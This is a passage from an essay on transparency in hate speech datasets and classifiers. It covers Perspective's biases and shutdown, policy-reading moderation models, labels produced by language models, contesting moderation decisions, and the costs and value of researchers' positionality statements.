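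Outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but can't explain them. For example, it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. The cause might be who labelled the Hindi texts, what instructions they had or which texts they saw, but Jigsaw did not publish enough about its annotation for anyone to find out. Hartmann and colleagues add, fairly, that Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors, so Perspective's faults are unusually well known and may be no worse than theirs.

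Outsiders will soon be unable to test Perspective on new sentences unless Jigsaw releases the models. Jigsaw is closing the classifier on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers will still be able to study, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

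Few model cards contain as much as the one for Perspective. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, and 33% of those sections discussed the training data, so only about a quarter of all cards discussed the data in that section. Just 17% had a section on limitations. The study covers every kind of model, and practice may have changed in the four years since its data were collected. A dataset's definition of hate speech is presumably missing more often than the name of the dataset, because it is a finer detail.

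Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. This short time is encouraging, but an outsider can write such a card only from what the developers and curators have already published. If the curators never recorded why they excluded a group, an outsider cannot supply the reason.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

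Jigsaw attributes the closure partly to falling demand for a standalone tool as AI has improved. One alternative is a language model that reads a platform's policy each time it classifies a post. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for this purpose that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), users supply their own definitions, categories and thresholds.

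In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) compare the older method of training a classifier on labelled posts with a newer one, in which a platform puts its policy in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. If the policy changes, the platform can edit the prompt without relabelling any posts.

Putting the policy in the prompt seems to make the classifier much more transparent, because anyone with access to the prompt can read rules that curators once had to describe separately, such as one that excludes white people as targets. The gain depends on whether the model follows the policy and how it classifies cases the policy doesn't settle.

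*To Jev or Not?* tested seven current models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's own written definition. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decisions in the six set-ups built to choose among fixed answers. Across all seven models, agreement with the dataset's labels rose significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons, fell significantly in 8 and showed no clear change in 12. One model changed its answers on 21% of the texts in the Dynamically Generated dataset, correcting 7% of all texts and getting another 14% wrong. Even a model trained specifically to follow policies agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

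The labels may be inconsistent, so these results don't prove that the models ignored the definitions. GPT-6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 0.976 on HateCheck, where researchers wrote the sentences to fit the definition, but 0.682 on the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus. Inconsistent labels could explain some of that gap, although real comments are also harder to classify than invented sentences.

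A better test is to change the policy and see whether the model's decisions change too. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, did this with two small models. Each model first sorted 500 tweets from the Davidson dataset into "remove" and "allow" without a policy. It then sorted them again under a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, and under a strict one, which removes all slurs and offensive language. They report that the models changed between 48% and 73% of the decisions that conflicted with the new policy, and treat the unchanged decisions as resistance from the models' earlier training.

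The real resistance is probably lower. Barreto and colleagues counted every tweet that a model had removed as a conflict with the permissive policy, even though that policy also bans some of them, and every tweet that a model had allowed as a conflict with the strict policy, even if nothing in it was offensive. A model that kept removing the banned tweets or allowing the inoffensive ones was following its instructions. The researchers then trained one of the models further on examples of the strict policy. It removed at least 75% of the hateful and offensive tweets that it had originally allowed, but only 5% of the tweets that were neither. The policy requires the model to leave harmless tweets alone, yet the researchers present the 5% figure as a failure.

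Small changes in a policy's wording or punctuation can also alter decisions without anyone changing a value judgement. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of one moderation policy and had it classify requests that users had typed to create playlists. The model was almost equally accurate on average with a version that had altered punctuation (78.90%) and a more concise version (78.97%), but some requests would have been blocked under one and allowed under the other. GPT-4o-mini is an old model as of late 2026, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes.

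The table compares where someone would have to look for each judgement in the two kinds of classifier.

| Judgement | Classifier trained on labels | Classifier that reads a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups can be targets | The curators' definition and the labels | The policy |
| Which examples to learn from | The curators' search terms | The model developer's training data |
| Whether an unclear remark is an insult or a stereotype | The annotators' labels | The model's earlier training, unless the policy covers the case |
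| How likely hate must be before the classifier flags a post | The aggregation rule and the platform's threshold | The policy, the model's earlier training and the platform's threshold |
| Why the rule is right | The curators' reflexive documentation | A similar account by whoever wrote the policy |

Policies help most with the first row, because platforms can state and change these rules directly and other people can challenge them. Transparency may decline in the next two rows. Khurana and colleagues could trace a failure on transgender people to two labelled examples because they had the training data. If a model that is given a policy fails in the same way, a user can rewrite the policy and test it again, but usually can't search the developer's data for the cause. Khurana and colleagues left large language models out of *DEFVERIFY* partly because researchers don't always know what data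 those models were trained on.

A policy also contains the rule without the reason for it. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the rationale for it. If the log also covered changes of substance, it would be a form of reflexive documentation. It would be easier to keep than most because the platform would write each entry when it made the change. Palla and colleagues recognise that logging every comma would be a burden, but their experiment shows that a comma can matter. A sensible compromise might be to save every version and rerun a fixed set of test posts after each change, but record reasons only for changes in meaning.

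According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks than models that apply a written policy. A platform that uses a written policy still needs labelled posts to check whether the model applies it as intended, so somebody has to choose those posts and decide on the right answers.

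### Labels produced by language models

Language models increasingly supply the labels too. GPT-4o labelled about 98% of the comments in *ToxiREX*, and the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists labelling stored content among the model's intended uses. A curator can write a policy, have the model label a million posts, and train a smaller and cheaper classifier on the result.

The smaller classifier then depends on both the curator's policy and the larger model's earlier training. If the policy excludes white people as targets but the larger model flags insults to them anyway, the smaller classifier will learn to do the same. If the curator also uses the larger model to label the test posts, the smaller one will score well because its answers match the faulty labels. Her documentation could describe the policy correctly and report high accuracy without giving readers any sign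 that the classifier violates the policy.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers have used toxicity scores from Perspective to label training data, trained new models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models. Developers also used it to filter toxic text out of training data for language models. Perspective flags too many posts in African American English, so this filtering removed a disproportionate amount of harmless text in the dialect. Testing the finished model with Perspective could not have revealed the loss, because the test had the same bias as the filter.

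To avoid the problem, curators need some labels that don't come from the model. They could have people label a random sample under the same policy, without seeing the model's answers, and publish how often the people and the model disagree for each target group. They should also publish the full prompt and the exact version of the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend similar disclosures whenever a language model judges toxicity, and prefer human labels for new evaluations. In the first sense of transparency, these disclosures would be about as good as ordinary annotation guidelines. They would still leave out the values that the model acquired from its developer, which curators can't document because they don't know them.

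### Contesting a decision

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. The toxicity card would support at least one complaint. If a website deleted a comment based only on its Perspective score, the commenter could point out that the classifier was not meant for fully automated moderation.

A dataset's documentation is less useful in an appeal, because a platform doesn't have to accept the curators' definition. A user whose post "White people can't cook" was flagged could show that the classifier had departed from its curators' rule, but the platform might reply that its own rules protect white people. Rizwan and colleagues found that few dataset papers even mention the rules of the platform their texts came from.

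A classifier that reads the platform's own policy could close that gap. But Palla and colleagues point out that adapting the policy for a machine makes the prompt a separate document from the policy that people read. If the platform publishes only the version for people, a user may argue about a rule that the classifier never received. When the classifier makes a mistake, even the platform may not know whether the cause was the wording of the prompt, the model's interpretation of it or both.

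Some systems give reasons for their decisions. *To Jev or Not?* tested models that answered a separate question for each part of a definition, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive. A fixed rule then combined the answers. A user could see, for example, that the model had judged her post to be abusive and to target white people, and she could dispute either point. The method made decisions easier to inspect but not more accurate overall. On three of the datasets, it significantly improved agreement with the labels in 6 of 30 comparisons and reduced it in 11. On HateCheck, the share of hateful sentences that one model found fell from 76% to 17%, because it wrongly answered "no" to questions that had to be "yes" for a post to count as hate. *To Jev or Not?* therefore warns against treating these answers as verified reasons for punishing a user, or as a substitute for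 human review and appeal.

The best argument for an appeal also depends on why a post is hard to judge. If "I will take this bitch out" is about walking a dog, the person who wrote it should supply that context. More context would not help the person who wrote "I hate boomers", who has to argue that age should not be a protected characteristic. If the curators had documented their decision to protect age, along with the alternatives they rejected, that person would have something definite to argue against. Neither writer could tell from a hate score of 0.9 which kind of argument to make. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers on models that deal with subjective judgements, and found that researchers had rarely studied how well such models convey to users that people disagree.

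## Do statements about researchers' positions produce reflection, and what do they cost?

Supporters of reflexive documentation hope that it will improve datasets as well as explain them, because curators who have to write down their reasons may reconsider some of them. The closest tests come from fields related to hate speech research, and none followed curators while they built a dataset. Much of the other evidence is about positionality statements, and a curator could write a long one without explaining any of the dataset's labels.

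### What researchers write about themselves

FAccT is an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In 2024 its organisers recommended that authors include a positionality statement, and many more authors began to do so. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) analysed every such statement at the conference from 2018 to 2024.

They found some thoughtful statements, but also a pattern of authors listing aspects of their identity without discussing what difference these had made. They also found that authors reflected little on the effects of working for a company. This omission would matter for hate speech data too, since some research on moderation comes from companies that moderate content.

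Some authors also cited their identity to excuse choices of method. For example, a curator might write that her dataset covers only English because everyone on her team grew up speaking it. But the team could have hired annotators who speak other languages, so the real reason has to do with money, time or priorities.

*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) analysed 416 papers from the FAccT conference to find out how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic its research is. In their position statement, the researchers identify themselves as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, say they work in the United Kingdom and list their fields. But they don't connect any of this to a decision about the papers, so readers have to guess whether, for example, coming from Iran made someone quicker to notice Western assumptions.

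The statement in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about AI assistants and disability, is more useful. The first author uses a wheelchair and told participants about her disability, usually early in the session. The team believes this made them franker about their frustrations. But when a question wasn't working, she sometimes offered an experience of her own as an example, which the team says may have led participants towards similar answers. Readers therefore know which answers to treat with caution. A hate speech curator who belongs to a targeted group could write a similar statement about training her annotators. They might learn more from her about coded insults but be less willing to disagree with her.

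*Exploring Positionality in HCI* (Singh, Dechant and colleagues, 2025) reviews statements from 11 years of papers at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and surveys 75 researchers in the field. It too finds that authors seldom discuss how their positions influenced the research, and that researchers often see the statements as box-ticking. It concludes that statements can be valuable but shouldn't be treated as a sign of rigour, and that authors should decide what to include in them.

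Both conferences attract researchers who study people and values, so authors who publish datasets elsewhere may have even less practice at this kind of writing. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed experiments from leading AI conferences in which language models take on invented personas, and found that none of them acknowledged positionality. These experiments resemble hate speech research in that the researchers choose the categories that represent people. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (de Sousa, 2024) found that some researchers in that field write explicit statements, but most apply the idea only implicitly.

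FAccT's current instructions, updated in August, make the statement optional and exclude it from the page limit (ACM FAccT, 2026). FAccT asks authors to explain how their background and experiences "inform or shape the work", which many earlier authors left out. If the statement might identify the authors, they must omit it from the version that reviewers read.

An author can therefore write the statement after reviewers have accepted the paper, when it's too late to change the study. Reviewers also can't ask for a better one. This encourages authors to reflect on their positions after the work more than during it. The instructions sensibly require authors to discuss the limitations of their methods in the main text. If nobody on a curator's team could judge abuse of older people, for example, she should write that beside the definition of hate, where users of the dataset will see it.

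### Do prompts to reflect change people's judgements?

In *Label from Somewhere*, Anne Arzberger and her colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to reflect while they judged texts. The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. They then reread the advertisements, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reaction, and explained why. Five also gave one-hour interviews.

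Some workers reconsidered their judgements. One described the job advertisement as "very fair", but later pointed out that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Others recognised gaps in their knowledge. One woman wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. A hate speech annotator who recognised a similar gap could mark a post as "unsure" instead of guessing.

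Other workers gave very short answers, such as the single word "Women". One worker explained that an advertisement for luxury products could make poorer people feel excluded, but she tagged the passage with her gender. Anyone who saw only the tag would have misunderstood her reason.

The study had no control group, because every worker received the prompts. The woman who changed her mind about the job advertisement had also read it a second time, which alone might have changed her view. The researchers had also deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness. The results show that some people can reflect on their position while labelling, but not how much the prompts contributed.

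The prompts were also emotionally difficult for some people. One man found it painful to remember trying to assimilate as a child. A white woman felt guilty when she thought about her advantages, and another was uncomfortable sharing personal details until she learned that the recruitment site would not pass them on. Such questions could be harder on hate speech annotators, who would answer them while reading abuse, some of it aimed at people like them.

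The workers spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts. At that rate, having three annotators label each of HateXplain's roughly 20,000 posts would take 16,000 hours and cost £144,000 at the study's pay of £9 an hour. The real cost would be lower because each annotator would need the introduction only once, but few teams could afford to do this for every label. Curators make far fewer decisions than annotators, so a team could easily spend a quarter of an hour on each curation decision.

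However, curators might be less frank than the crowdworkers because their names appear on their papers. One worker said that typing alone at his computer made him much more comfortable sharing details.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, used a control group, but she tested people who read documentation, not people who write it. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use security cameras to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. She also gave them 171 photographs of faces, about 71% of them of men and 89% of people who appeared to be white. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet stating that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white.

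The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning the project. Boyd then interviewed them and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end. The table shows when the engineers first mentioned an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
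| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet may well have helped, but the groups were small. If it had no effect, random assignment alone would give the group that had it a lead at least this large about 15% of the time. Boyd also coded the sessions herself from screen recordings that showed who had a datasheet.

The engineers' comments as they read are stronger evidence. Four raised their first issue while looking at the datasheet. Another joked early on that face detection was "scary", then dismissed several of the datasheet's answers as irrelevant to the task. On learning that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in the photographs, this engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". This suggests that it can be worth stating in a dataset's documentation that an analysis was not done.

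The engineers who noticed an issue still disagreed about it. One asked whether saving a $500 ring was worth risking people's lives through a false alarm. Another thought that missing a thief would be worse. Curators of hate speech data disagree about false alarms and misses in the same way, and raising the question in a document can't resolve their disagreement.

All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually raised an issue, eight of them only in the interview. Boyd suggests that just asking people about ethics could help a great deal, but that a regular form might teach them to answer "no" out of habit. She thinks occasional prompts might work better. For a hate speech dataset, a colleague could question the curators when they choose their search terms and again when they settle disagreements between annotators, while there is still time to change those decisions.

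Research on the people who write documentation is harder to apply. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews with 14 practitioners at one technology company, who answered a datasheet's questions. The researchers wanted to learn what practitioners needed from such forms, not to test whether the questions led anyone to build a different dataset.

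### Can biased authors report their own biases?

In *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023), Jukka Savolainen and three colleagues argue that nobody can write a credible positionality statement, because the position that biases a researcher's work also limits how well they can describe that position. For example, a curator who regards contempt for men as harmless is unlikely to list that view among her blind spots, because she doesn't think she is missing anything.

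This is a good reason to distrust a curator's list of her own biases, and an even better reason to distrust her assurance that she has none. It's less of a problem for a record of her decisions, because readers can check in the guidelines that she excluded men as targets, whether or not she understands why she did it. They can sometimes check her stated reason too. For example, if she wrote that abuse of men was too rare to matter, someone could count how often it occurs.

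Savolainen and colleagues also consider the statements unnecessary. They believe that science reduces bias because researchers search for truth collectively and compete under shared rules, not because of individuals' biographical details. They would rather improve those rules and insist on transparent methods. But other researchers can't criticise a search list or a rule about target groups that they have never seen, so a record of decisions is part of the transparency that Savolainen and colleagues want. Their argument therefore counts against publishing biographies much more than against publishing reasons. Collective criticism also tends to miss assumptions that all the critics share, as Harding pointed out.

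Pownall and Cordoba, in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, defend the practice by arguing that researchers' commitments and experiences influence their questions, data and interpretations in every field. They accept that many authors reduce the statements to checklists of identity, and say that a good statement must explain how the author's position influenced the research.

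A reader of their article asked what someone who studies the gaps between prime numbers could put in a positionality statement. Pownall replied that the researcher's whole career might depend on one hypothesis about those gaps. The reader answered that the value of a proof depends on whether it is correct. Another commenter, a mathematician, said that mathematicians state their assumptions and explain why they chose them, so they may already have been writing positionality statements.

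Hate speech curators have more to explain than mathematicians do, because nobody can prove that a label is right. But the mathematician's remark suggests that they could explain much of it by stating their assumptions, without describing themselves. In *Positionality statements in science*, Karhulahti (2024) argues that positionality statements can be useful in many fields "when they are used knowingly", and wants researchers to assess whether one would contribute to their work.

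### Stereotypes and authority

Schroeder and colleagues worry that when authors disclose an identity without explaining its effect, readers will rely on stereotypes. Suppose a curator writes only that she is Muslim. Without knowing how she labelled #BanIslam, one reader might assume that she labels any criticism of Islam as hate, while another might trust her more than other curators to recognise anti-Muslim abuse.

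Such guesses can easily be wrong. In Sap and colleagues' study of annotators, race made no clear difference to how people rated posts in African American English, but conservative politics did. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022), a review of privacy studies, suggests that statements needn't always include identity, and that researchers' political beliefs, training and views about knowledge may sometimes be more relevant. But it also notes that a statement can usefully tell readers whether a researcher belongs to the community under study.

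Belonging to a community doesn't make a researcher's conclusions correct, and neither does admitting to privilege. The same review states that positionality statements do not confer legitimacy. *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* argues that white researchers can use them to relieve their guilt and reassert their authority over people of colour, especially women. For example, an all-white team might acknowledge its privilege and then define anti-Black racism without consulting any Black people. The acknowledgement would make the team look more careful without changing any labels.

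### Who bears the cost of disclosure?

Massoud (2022), in *The price of positionality*, argues that a tiny minority of researchers carries most of the burden of disclosure. In socio-legal studies, Massoud's field, women and members of ethnic minorities are the most likely to disclose how their position shapes their research. The review of privacy studies fits this pattern, since only a minority of its papers reported positionality, and those that did often disclosed the researchers' marginalised identities.

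Massoud draws partly on his own career. At a job interview, a senior law professor questioned him about his immigration from Sudan, his childhood and his languages, but never about his research. US employment law prohibited direct questions about ethnicity and national origin, but Massoud needed the job and felt powerless to refuse to answer. A junior curator could feel similarly powerless if a conference made identity statements compulsory.

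He proposes that more researchers write about their positions, so that the burden no longer falls on a few. This would make the practice look less unusual, but the risks would still be unequal. A gay curator in a country that criminalises homosexuality could lose far more by stating his sexuality than a heterosexual curator would. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), a review of research on neurodiversity, warns that disclosing a neurodivergent identity can have negative consequences and argues against a universal requirement.

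Disclosure can also make colleagues take someone less seriously. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes AI ethics workers who tried to win respect for their work by presenting it as objective and quantitative, and others who spoke from their own experience and found that this discredited them. In hate speech research, readers might likewise dismiss a Black curator's labels as activism but accept identical labels from a white team as neutral.

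Disclosure is riskier when the audience is the general public. In a survey of scientists who study psychedelic drugs (*Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances*), 51% supported openness about personal use. Openness with colleagues seemed feasible to 67%, but public openness seemed feasible to only 41%. Drug use is illegal in many places, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many hate speech researchers feel the same way, but curators could have a similar reason to tell colleagues things they would not publish.

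Some positionality statements have reached a hostile audience. In *'Positionality Statements' Undermine Scientific Integrity*, Wright (2025) describes posting on X an "especially absurd example" in which the authors disclosed their gender and their feminism. This is mockery rather than harassment, but it shows that people outside a field find these statements and circulate them.

Hate speech curators have more reason than most researchers to worry about harassment, because they study people who abuse strangers online. None of these studies measured how often curators are harassed or whether a positionality statement makes it more likely, so the size of the risk is unknown. The harm could still be serious, because an abuser can choose insults based on the religion or sexuality that a curator discloses, and the curator can't fully withdraw the statement after publication. Leaving out names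 gives little protection in a small team, as it did for Waseem's 16 experts.

*Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender* gives a historical reason for this imbalance. Researchers often turned to reflexivity because they studied people from a position of privilege, and the paper describes the method as "founded for the white researcher". A curator who belongs to a targeted group may have to reveal a vulnerability, whereas someone who writes about her privilege admits to an advantage.

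### Anonymous review

The third objection in *Positionality and Its Problems* is that disclosure undermines the norms that keep research impartial. In *Reading up on the purpose, pros and cons of positionality statements*, Glessmer describes how this could happen in peer review. Reviewers might work out who the authors are, or treat them better or worse because of their identity. Authors might then emphasise or even invent an identity to improve their chances.

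FAccT's instructions avoid most of these problems, since reviewers don't see a statement that could identify anyone. But some authors may not bother to write one. The software engineering researchers in de Sousa's study named anonymous review as one obstacle, along with the belief in their field that its research is objective.

A record of decisions can usually go through anonymous review. A curator can tell reviewers that she excluded dominant groups, and explain which alternatives she considered and why she rejected them, without revealing who she is. Reviewers can then challenge her reasons before the dataset comes out.

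### Disclosing decisions instead of identities

Curators could avoid many of these drawbacks by publishing their decisions and reasons, and mentioning an identity only where it explains a decision. Suppose three German women build a dataset of abuse in German and Turkish. They could report that a Turkish-speaking colleague chose the Turkish search terms and that the team consulted no Kurdish speakers, so the dataset may miss anti-Kurdish slurs. A user could then add search terms or choose another dataset. The curators would not need to state their own nationality or gender.

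The main difficulty is that curators may not know which parts of their identity explain a decision. Savolainen and colleagues' first objection applies here, because a curator may sincerely believe that her religion did not influence her definition of hate. She should therefore reflect on much more than she publishes, preferably with someone likely to disagree with her. *Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research*, a study by engineering education researchers, could help her decide what to consider. It found that researchers' positions affected their choice of topic, their ideas about knowledge and reality, their methods, their relations with participants and how they communicated. She could go through these privately and publish whatever changed the dataset.

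Readers would lose some information under this approach. If a curator doesn't mention her background, they can't tell whether it was irrelevant or she was afraid to disclose it. But she can often turn an experience into a reason that other people can assess. Someone who has received abuse might label a post as hate speech if it reveals the target's home address, even if it contains no threat. She could explain that such posts frighten people and make an attack easier, without adding that it happened to her. Readers wouldn't know she had first-hand knowledge, but they could still judge her argument.

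The rule for disclosing employers and funders should be stricter, because a curator may not notice their influence. FAccT has a separate section for competing interests, and *Whose Personae?* recommends that researchers disclose their funding alongside their positionality. If a platform's employee builds a dataset around that platform's rules, she should name her employer even if she is sure that it didn't influence the dataset. Readers need to know that the company may benefit from a narrow definition of hate, and naming her employer is usually less dangerous for her than disclosing her religion or sexuality.
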